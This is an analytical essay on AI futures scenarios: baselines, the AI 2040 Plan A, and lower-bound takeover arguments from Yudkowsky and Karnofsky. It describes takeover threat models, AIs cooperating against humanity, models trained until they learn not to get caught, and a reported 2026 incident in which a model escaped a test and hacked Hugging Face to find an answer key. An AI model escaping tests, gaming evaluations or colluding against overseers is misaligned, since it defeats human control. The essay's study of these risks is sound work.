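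Many of the smaller conclusions come from research on people today. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson notes that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. People therefore need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, with breaks at least every hour or so. Hanson concludes that many jobs for ems will last about an hour, because an employer can copy a rested em, have the copy do the job and then delete it without paying for a break.

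Hanson also assumes fairly little regulation and little coordination between governments. This makes the world easier to analyse, because economists have better theories of competition than of future legislation. It also shows the obstacles a law would face. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage for ems would have to explain what happens when a neighbouring city refuses to enforce one and grows much faster.

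However, a simplified world differs from the best-guess baseline that OMB asks for. Governments would probably respond to an economy that doubled every month. A policy compared with Hanson's world could therefore get credit for changes that governments would have made anyway, just as the town's barrier gets too much credit when the planner has not heard about the dam.

Hanson says he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures in which his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures. If both figures were exact and the analysis were useful only when the assumptions hold, the figures would imply that the assumptions have about a one in three chance of holding (0.1 ÷ 0.3). But it's hard to say what would count as a useful analysis, so it would be hard to show that either figure was wrong.

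The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's friend and colleague, is far more sceptical. On Econlib, he wrote that he could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century. Multiplied by Hanson's 30%, this would make the analysis useful in about 0.3% of futures. Even if ems arrived, Caplan thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would make the world economy double every month. He argued that such growth would have to get past bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, at an ever faster rate. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and that the book was mainly about what happens after people overcome the obstacles.

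Caplan also accused Hanson of often painting the age of em in a favourable light, retreating to "I'm only describing it" when someone objects, and then going back to advocating it. Hanson reminds readers frightened by subsistence wages that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived on the equivalent. Caplan thought no parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future. Hanson answered, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". He saw his job as making sure they kept important considerations in mind.

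The book's emphasis gives the charge some support. Caplan pointed out that it has very little on biological humans, who become rich and idle almost overnight. Hanson explained that the whole age lasts only a year or two by human clocks, so not much happens to them. But ems live through thousands of years in that time. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had even a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, which matches a hundred generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%). Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would be safe.

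Scott Alexander liked the book but, in his Slate Star Codex review, called it a manifesto, among other things. Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards the best institutions, and these turn out to include prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. Alexander thought this was a dangerous way to forecast. The same approach had led the engineer John Watkins to predict in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

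This seems to me a more serious problem than the book's tone. Hanson may describe an efficient world neutrally, but if his idea of efficiency includes the reforms he already wanted, his baseline will make them look inevitable.

### What happens by default?

Climate researchers have argued about baselines for longer than AI researchers. Around 2011 they adopted four pathways for greenhouse gases, named after how much extra heating each would cause by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre and leads to nearly 5°C of warming. It was designed to represent the high end of futures without climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual".

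In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called it misleading to label the emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". RCP8.5 would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while the policies of the time pointed to about 3°C of warming. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in *PNAS*. Its total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions, and they considered it the best match up to the middle of the century.

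The two sides were partly talking about different periods, since a pathway can fit the first few decades and still be a bad guess for 2100. The label affects how much a policy appears to achieve. A policy that holds warming to 2°C prevents almost three degrees of warming compared with RCP8.5, but about one degree compared with the path that Hausfather and Peters thought likely.

People who write about AI disagree widely about what to expect by default. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has described what he expects if people pay little attention to the risks. In the stories he tells in "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe" (2023), companies notice early problems, such as AI systems that lie, and train the systems until the problems seem to go away. The systems may only have learned not to get caught. Commercial pressure discourages anyone from stopping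 to check, and eventually there are so many capable AI systems that they could defeat humanity if they worked together.

Like any warning, this default would stop being the future to expect if companies and governments heeded it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from a very different default. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. They expect AI to spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work and people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend making society more resilient and oppose drastic steps such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They say the phrase "normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription, so readers at least know that the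 baseline includes advice.

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument concerns how fast institutions adopt new tools, so the rapid gains in what AI can do since 2025 don't settle it. In November 2025, they published a joint article with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about whether and when companies will do so.

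The British Government Office for Science responds to this disagreement by offering all five of its futures for 2030 as a "shared baseline" for officials who would otherwise each start from their own picture of AI. This is close to the Mercatus Center's advice to use several baselines. But the office gives the futures no probabilities, so an official who finds that a policy helps in two of them and does harm in three still can't tell whether to adopt it.

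### Plan A and its rivals

AI 2040: Plan A contains a baseline, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030, and a benchmark plan, in which the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the benchmark "the least bad plan we currently know of".

The authors don't all think 2030 is the most likely date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they wanted each scenario to have a different default year because they are uncertain, and that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner. A reader who expects it in 2060 would have a different baseline, with no superintelligence around 2030 to delay.

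The details come partly from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each side inspects the other's sites, and everyone stops training new models but keeps serving customers with existing ones. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

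Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. The first is to buy time by banning the explosive progress that would come from AI systems improving themselves at full speed. The second is to publish nearly everything about how companies train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous methods, or a chatbot trained to favour its maker's preferred candidate.

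Publishing the methods also helps with the third principle, spreading AI among many companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several companies in one country would not be enough, since that country's government could nationalise them all.

The fourth principle is to keep progress reversible, because companies keep building data centres during the slowdown, and a race that restarted would go faster than the original one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls the extra computing power "dry tinder". Kokotajlo roughly guesses that ten times as much computing power would make research three times as fast, and that a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast, which would shorten a year-long takeoff to about five weeks.

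The two governments therefore agree on ways to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. Each can trigger kill switches in the other's data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would rather destroy the chips than let the rival take them. These measures are meant to give two frightened governments an alternative to firing missiles at each other's territory.

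Even so, life changes very quickly. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and fees on computing power and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult, which rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. That year, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the governments pause. Vast numbers of these AIs then spend five years working out how to make their successors safe, inside guarded data centres where AIs from other companies watch them. In 2040 regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence.

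In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains why the plan does not take longer. Agreements break down. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The team estimates that a country that had hidden 1.5% of the world's chips could use them to build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, developers could train such an AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

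The authors' shorter stories cover four other plans that an American president might choose in 2029. In a supplement, Lifland estimated how each would turn out. The table gives the figures as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to an AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
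| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI to gain time, by cyberattack or by force | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
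| S | Agrees with other countries to stop frontier development for years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C and D. The estimates still show how much the choice of baseline matters. Plan A adds 47 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a takeover compared with Plan D, but only 27 compared with C+, the appropriate baseline for someone who expects the government to regulate its own companies anyway.

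Plan D is the closest thing to a baseline. All five authors who gave probabilities considered it the most likely path, with estimates ranging from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Larsen). In this scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. For what follows, the authors refer readers to the racing ending of AI 2027, which began as a prediction and now serves as the future that Plan A has to improve on.

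The authors take Plan S more seriously than any other alternative to Plan A. They say it might be better than Plan A, and it is simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect Plan S's halt to collapse within a decade or so, and by then researchers would have learned less about safety than under Plan A. The choice depends mainly on how long a deal with China would last and how hard it is to make AI safe. Soares, who is more pessimistic about making AI safe, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He hopes that trying it would give world leaders enough evidence to switch to Plan S.

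### Doing better than Plan A

The justification Alexander remembers best for publishing such an odd document is that "it's supposed to be a floor". When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or weaker safety rules to compete with China, he wants voters to ask where the proposal leads and, if the outcome isn't as good as Plan A, to consider demanding something better.

This test compares rival plans, so Plan A can pass it and still fail in practice. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe under the plan at 15% and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding a takeover leaves a 28% chance of one. The two estimates are consistent only if some takeovers fall short of total catastrophe, or if the two men had different versions of the plan in mind. Neither risk would be acceptable for an aeroplane, so the case for the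 plan rests entirely on the comparison with its rivals.

The odds that anyone adopts Plan A are also low, and the sources disagree about them. The interview summary gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", while the supplement gives 3–15%. The gap may come partly from the looser wording and partly from when the estimates were made. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that one of its models had broken out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face while looking for an answer key. According to the host of the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo then raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

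A plan's chance of being adopted matters to anyone deciding what to campaign for. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of Plan A by one percentage point or the chance of C+ by three, in both cases at the expense of Plan D. By Lifland's estimates, the first would reduce the chance of a takeover by 0.47 points (1% of 47) and the second by 0.6 points (3% of 20). It would then be better to campaign for C+, the less ambitious plan, even though Plan A would lead to a better outcome if adopted.

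Several critics disagree with the baseline rather than the plan itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee said it all seemed so implausible that he was not sure where to start, and described a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the controls on computing violate the spirit of constitutional rights to free speech and privacy, and called the threat behind them made up. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which collects these responses, objects that Naam is comparing the plan with a world where AI development goes at full speed without serious accidents. Naam would presumably reply that he expects such a world. The two sides would have to settle what to expect without the plan before they could usefully discuss the controls.

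Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the same point more even-handedly. He thinks the critics' position makes sense if AI is a normal technology but makes no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030, and he doesn't know which is true.

A rough calculation shows when Plan A is worth adopting for someone in his position. Suppose the plan adds 47 points to the chance of avoiding disaster if superintelligence is near. If it is not near, suppose the lost progress and the new government powers do as much harm as a 5-point increase in the chance of disaster. The plan is then worth adopting for anyone who puts the chance of near-term superintelligence above about 10% (0.1 × 47 ≈ 0.9 × 5). If the harm is twice as large, the threshold rises to about 18%. The 5-point figure is invented, and critics such as Naam would probably choose a much higher one.

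Buterin suggested that the two sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them both more open to a slowdown. Each side could accept the deal because each expects to be proved right. According to the same commentary, the deal would be hard to enforce, since AI companies have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

Other critics accept the baseline but doubt the story. One thought China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that keeps it behind. This objection has some force because the scenario allots 35% of computing power and robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. Another could not imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres because Canada would be easy to invade. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario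 has 50% growth in a single year. Slower growth would shrink the dividend, but the argument for slowing down would still hold.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, pointed out that when a benchmark plan is told as a story, readers find it hard to tell which parts the authors recommend and which they included for realism. This matters to anyone trying to improve on Plan A, because a rival plan should not be judged worse for leaving out an event that the authors merely thought likely. Larsen referred Ngo to a supplement that separates the recommendations from the parts included for realism.

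*Additional research for Plan A* invites competing scenarios, including some that change its assumptions and others for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. Kokotajlo has also begun to argue for smaller steps that don't need China's agreement. According to Hamamoto, he recommended at a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI companies be far more open and cut the share of their computing power they devote to AI research from around half to something like 10%.

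## When can a scenario show that the real outcome would be at least as bad?

Companies often pay security testers to break into their networks. If a tester gets in within an afternoon, using tools that anyone can download, the company learns that a skilled criminal could do at least as well, whatever method the criminal might choose. A lower-bound scenario applies the same reasoning to the future, with one described disaster in place of the break-in.

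Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He offers a "lower-bound model" of a conflict with an AI much smarter than people, in which the AI obtains nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) and uses it to kill everyone at once. A real AI might do something quite different, but Yudkowsky expects that losing to it would be at least as deadly.

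### The steps of the argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A described plan is feasible, so an agent with certain abilities could carry it out and get a certain result.
2. The adversary has those abilities and wants that result.
3. The adversary can find this plan, or another that it judges at least as good.
4. Therefore the adversary will do at least as well as the plan would.

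The conclusion follows because extra options never make the best option worse. Let *S* be the set of plans the adversary could carry out, and let *v*(*x*) be how well plan *x* would serve it. For any plan *x*₀ in the set,

*v*(best plan in *S*) ≥ *v*(*x*₀)

The author therefore needs only one example. A mediocre chess player can show that her position is lost by finding one winning line for her opponent. A grandmaster might win another way, probably sooner.

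The security tester's argument is strong because she actually broke in. Nobody can demonstrate Yudkowsky's plan that way, so he has to rely on what physics and engineering seem to allow.

The inequality also measures success by the adversary's own standards. If a burglar learns that the owner of a painting he wants would sell it for very little, his best plan is also the least harmful. To get from "at least as good for the AI" to "at least as bad for people", Yudkowsky also needs the premise that what suits the AI best would be terrible for us. He bases this mostly on two ideas he expects readers to know already. One is orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals would give an AI reason to gather resources and stop people interfering.

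A workable plan shows the least that a capable agent can achieve, and it also sets an upper limit on how much power the task requires. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever first builds a safe, powerful AI will have to use it to stop others from building dangerous ones. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he does not advocate this and calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If destroying the chips would be enough, the easiest plan that works requires no more power than that.

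### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Readers who doubt that superintelligence is possible can reject Yudkowsky's argument. Holden Karnofsky offers them a more cautious version in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes only that AI systems can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer could do, and asks whether they could defeat humanity if they worked together. He leaves why they would try to other posts.

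His answer depends on how many copies could run. Suppose that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for a total of

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

So the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He assumes that the system would arrive fairly early, around 2036, and says a later date would only raise the number. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware.

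Karnofsky sketches some ways the AIs might attack, but his argument does not depend on any of them. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming without knowing the attackers' plan. Critics cannot defeat the argument by refuting a single step, but they also have fewer specific claims to check.

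The numbers look more plausible in 2026 than they did in 2022. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI could already do. The 90% interval is 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate compares the text that OpenAI's models generate in a day with the amount a person would think or need for the same work. Another method, which divides the company's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain, gives about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer.

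More recent estimates are larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the upper bound is nearly 2 billion with cheap models. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The number of copies that Karnofsky expected around 2036 may therefore be possible before 2030, although many companies would be running them.

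Copies can also work faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it at 10–100 times human speed. Three million copies at 30 times human speed would do as much thinking as 90 million people.

Models are further from meeting the assumption that each copy matches a skilled person. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by the Harvard and OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, which Barak takes as proof that it could carry out a long plan. But a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tested six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard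 for an employee. Models can outdo specialists on some problems and still fall short at an ordinary job, and many copies of such a model would share the same weaknesses.

Output also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of workers. According to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, limits on how much research can be done in parallel could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Three hundred million copies would therefore achieve less than their number suggests when one result has to come before the next.

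Karnofsky's boldest assumption is that the AIs cooperate with one another against people. Without it, their number matters much less. He argues that if they do, having many AIs in different companies and countries would not protect anyone, because what matters is the AIs' total strength compared with humans'. People's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way around it.

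### Lower bounds on change

Authors can make a similar argument about how much the world will change, without assuming anyone wants to do harm. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI progress had stopped completely in July 2026, the next 20 years would probably still bring a transformation comparable to the internet. Companies had barely begun to explore what existing models could do or build businesses around them.

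This is easier to accept than an argument about superintelligence, because the AI systems already exist. One in five US workers now gives AI tasks that they once handed to a coworker or contractor, according to an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults reported by Epoch AI. But Kokotajlo's claim is a guess with no calculation behind it, and "comparable to the internet" is too vague to check precisely. He also assumed that governments would let companies keep deploying the models they had. And a lower bound on change isn't a lower bound on harm, since most people are glad to have the internet.

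He thinks economic growth of 50% a year sounds fantastical to most people because they imagine the future as today's AI with better software around it. He then considers an AI that only matches the top human experts in every profession. The number of these AI workers would grow as fast as factories could make chips and robots, perhaps doubling every year.

A simple example shows why growth would be slow at first. Suppose there are 100 human workers and one equally productive AI worker, and the number of AI workers doubles each year. In the first year, the workforce grows by 1%, from 101 to 102. After seven years there are 128 AI workers, and over the next year the workforce grows by 56%, from 228 to 356. If the economy grows in proportion, years of slow growth can come just before a very large jump. The example leaves out shortages of land, energy or raw materials, which would slow growth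 and are among the things Kokotajlo's critics worry about.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, make the related argument that AI able to do research could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine that everything people invented in the hundred years after 1925 had arrived in ten, while politicians and voters still thought at their usual speed. On that timetable, the first atomic bomb would have exploded in 1927 and astronauts would have reached the Moon in 1929. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

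Imagining the twentieth century's technological progress compressed into a decade works as a lower bound on how hard AI would make it for governments to keep up, because it uses only technologies that turned out to be possible. If AI produced stranger technologies, or produced them faster, governments would presumably struggle even more. But it is doubtful that a century of progress can fit into a decade. Many twentieth-century inventions needed long experiments and huge factories, and faster thinking would not have made a crop grow sooner. The compressed decade would also have brought antibiotics and the polio vaccine, so faster progress would not have made everything worse.

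### One impossible step

A plan sets a lower bound only if the adversary could carry out every step. This is why critics of Yudkowsky's model have concentrated on its nanotechnology.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by titotal, the physicist who later criticised AI 2027's timeline model, examines the research behind these nanobots. The idea of building things molecule by molecule goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to do this with diamond-like materials. It hoped to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

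The group never placed a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface. As far as titotal could tell, its publications were all theoretical. In one, researchers simulated a tiny tool that was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on the surface. In four out of five attempts with the better of two designs, the tool pulled the atoms away again. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface atom by atom, so researchers could not see whether they had succeeded. Moriarty's team switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and built an atomic switch.

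titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Superhuman AI would speed this up, but perhaps not by as much as people expect, because accurate simulations can take weeks even on supercomputers and someone still has to prepare samples and repair equipment.

Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky was talking about what a superintelligence could do, and that the slow progress of a small, underfunded group of humans is weak evidence about that. Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system. One step that sceptics had doubted turned out to be possible, but the others may not be.

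Others argued over what would follow if the plan did fail. One commenter imagined Alice, who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, Alice says the ship will hit a sandbar and sink anyway. She could still be right, but her listeners should trust her somewhat less. Another commenter replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were only one way a saboteur might sink the ship.

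Probabilities make the disagreement clearer, though the numbers below are invented. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a superintelligence could find some way to overpower humanity, and then learns that the best-known example is impossible. Every example must fail if the general claim is false, but this one could also fail if the claim is true, because people might have picked a bad example.

| If the general claim is true, chance that the best-known example works | Confidence in the general claim after the example fails |
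|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 78% |

The second row suits someone who thinks humans are bad at guessing what a much smarter agent would do. On that view, neither a failed example nor one that merely sounds plausible matters much. Yudkowsky wrote that the known limits of nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point". If they aren't, the lower bound no longer supports his conclusion, which has to rest on his general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way.

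Many people who agree with Yudkowsky would accept this. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, they expect disaster because many kinds of evidence gradually changed their minds, not because of a deductive proof. That is a reasonable way to form a belief, but a critic can't refute it by finding one false premise.

### Defenders improve too

An attacker's options depend on what defenders are doing. A plan that would work today may fail in a few years because defenders will have better AI too, so we can't assume that more capable AI always means more harm.

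Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies leave security flaws in their software partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features earn more money. If writing code becomes almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between fixing flaws and adding features. AI could also watch the networks of hospitals and city halls that can't afford security staff around the clock.

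Suppose a program has 20 security flaws. The table gives invented probabilities that an attacker finds each flaw and that the developer fixes it first.

| | Attacker finds the flaw | Developer fixes it first | Flaws open to attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | 20% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Both sides use better AI | 80% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Only the attacker uses better AI | 80% | 30% | 11.2 |

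When both sides have better AI, the attacker is four times as good at finding flaws but has fewer to use. The bottom row describes a scenario in which the attacker has future AI but everyone else still has today's defences. That is realistic for a while if criminals adopt new tools faster than hospitals do, which Barak thinks may happen.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he considers most misuse by small groups manageable, but that bioweapons might favour the attacker. Defenders against bioweapons need to detect outbreaks early and make vaccines quickly, as well as write software. A lower bound could hold in biology but not in cybersecurity, so the argument has to be made separately for each field.

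Better defences help only if the AI systems running them aren't working with the attackers. Karnofsky's attackers include the AIs that people would be using for protection. Barak doubts that AI systems will collude like this. When current models misbehave, he says, what they do is still related to the task, such as following an instruction literally while ignoring its purpose. They don't generally pretend to do one job while pursuing a secret goal. As long as this holds, people can use one model to monitor another.

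OpenAI's escaped model, which hacked Hugging Face in 2026, fits Barak's description fairly well because it was apparently trying to get a good score on its test. Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and told OpenAI, was confused that the attacker seemed to want its cybersecurity data instead of its money. But Kokotajlo expects failures to become more ambitious as companies train AI on longer tasks, such as running a business for a year. Barak also says that scheming might emerge in more capable models. If it does, stronger AI defenders could make people less safe.

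### How likely is the lower bound?

A lower bound on how bad a conflict would be doesn't show how likely the conflict is. Even if a described plan shows that losing to a superintelligence would kill everyone, there could be only a 1% chance that such an AI is ever built and wants to fight. The probability has to come from Yudkowsky's separate arguments that making AI safe is extremely difficult.

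The bound is also no more certain than the plan behind it, and every step of that plan must be possible. If the plan has a 50% chance of being feasible, a reader who accepts the rest of the argument should be only 50% confident in the bound on that basis, however terrible the result it describes.

The other premises lower the number further. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a powerful AI will want to disempower people, a 50% chance that the plan is feasible if it does, and a 90% chance that the AI will then find this plan or a better one. The chance that all three hold is 18% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9). The true risk could be higher, because the AI might succeed some other way. If it has a 30% chance of doing so when the plan is infeasible, this adds 6 percentage points (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3), for a total of 24%. So 18% is a lower bound on the probability, but only for someone who accepts all three estimates.

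An AI that could succeed might still not try. If it expects to fail half the time, it may prefer to wait. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time until they see a good opportunity, as people do before a revolution. While they wait, defenders could improve or the AIs could grow stronger.

Karnofsky's version is attractive mainly because it assumes only human-level AI, which is more likely than superintelligence. People who give superintelligence a 20% chance might give human-level AI 70%. But his argument also requires hundreds of millions of copies to cooperate, and a reader has to estimate the chance of that too. His argument is better than Yudkowsky's for anyone who finds cooperation among human-level AIs easier to believe than a superintelligence that can build almost anything.

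### Starting from the bad outcome

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Barak asks readers to imagine that the transition to AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, then works back to what could have caused it. Barak describes five families of bad outcomes, which can overlap. A lower-bound argument needs an adversary who wants the outcome, so it fits some families much better than others.

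| Family | Who might want the result |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Terrorists, criminals or hostile states |
| Loss of control | The AI systems themselves |
| Power concentrated in a few people | Would-be dictators, though extreme inequality needs no plotter |
| A global shift towards authoritarian countries | Authoritarian governments |
| "Hot mess", a combination of many smaller failures | Nobody in particular |

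If AI turns out badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses cause a public backlash against AI, which slows data centre construction. Companies save their scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and restricts new models to security agencies and the AI laboratories. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually, one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

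The first strike is deliberate, but nobody planned the series of events that led to it. A reader who prepared only for a brilliant adversary would miss most of the events that made the war possible. Barak's method is better at finding such sequences, but it can't show that the real outcome would be at least as bad as the one he describes, because he chose the bad outcome at the start.

Barak's guess about which family is most likely depends partly on how he defined the hot mess. He calls it a catch-all, and a category that covers every combination of causes will get a lot of probability. Under a stricter definition, loss of control or misuse might be the most likely. Overall, he thinks things will more likely than not go well.

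He looks for measures that would help in most of the five families. Better methods for making AI trustworthy would reduce the risk of losing control, and would also let courts, legislators and journalists use AI to check on a government trying to seize power. Faster detection of disease outbreaks would be useful even if every attack in his essay proved impossible, since natural pandemics will still happen.

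## How can a scenario be graded after the fact?

Forecasters usually check their record with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the probabilities they gave with what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1.

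In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that settles one of the Millennium Prize problems, so the forecast's squared error is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. A 50% forecast would have had a squared error of 0.25.

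The rule rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.30 if she rounds up to 100%. Scenario writers have to round up, because every sentence in a story reads as fact. Lifland gave a probability of 10% or 20% to the goals that AI 2027's systems acquire. A grader who treated that passage as a certain forecast could expect to score it between 0.8 and 0.9, and would be penalizing the authors for a doubt they had stated elsewhere.

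The Brier score also handles lateness badly. On the question "Will this happen by June?", an event in July counts the same as one that never happens, but the difference matters when judging a scenario that gives dates.

Graders can use standard scoring methods for any probabilities the authors published alongside the story, but they have had to improvise ways to grade the story itself.

### Counting hits

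A reader with no connection to the authors runs a tracker that divides AI 2027 into 53 predictions. About a year after publication, the tracker sorted them as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody can test yet raises the figure to 61% (27 of 44), and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87% (27 of 31). Since the same table gives all three figures, a percentage like this means little without its denominator.

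The tracker found that most predictions about what AI can do were running late, while many about security and government were early. Its main example of an early event is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in the spring of 2026. The tracker matches this to Agent-2, the fictional system of early 2027, so it counts the event as about a year early.

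A year after AI 2027 came out, FutureSearch compared Mythos with a different passage from the scenario. In the late 2025 chapter, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code also makes it a good hacker. By that timeline, Mythos was a few months late.

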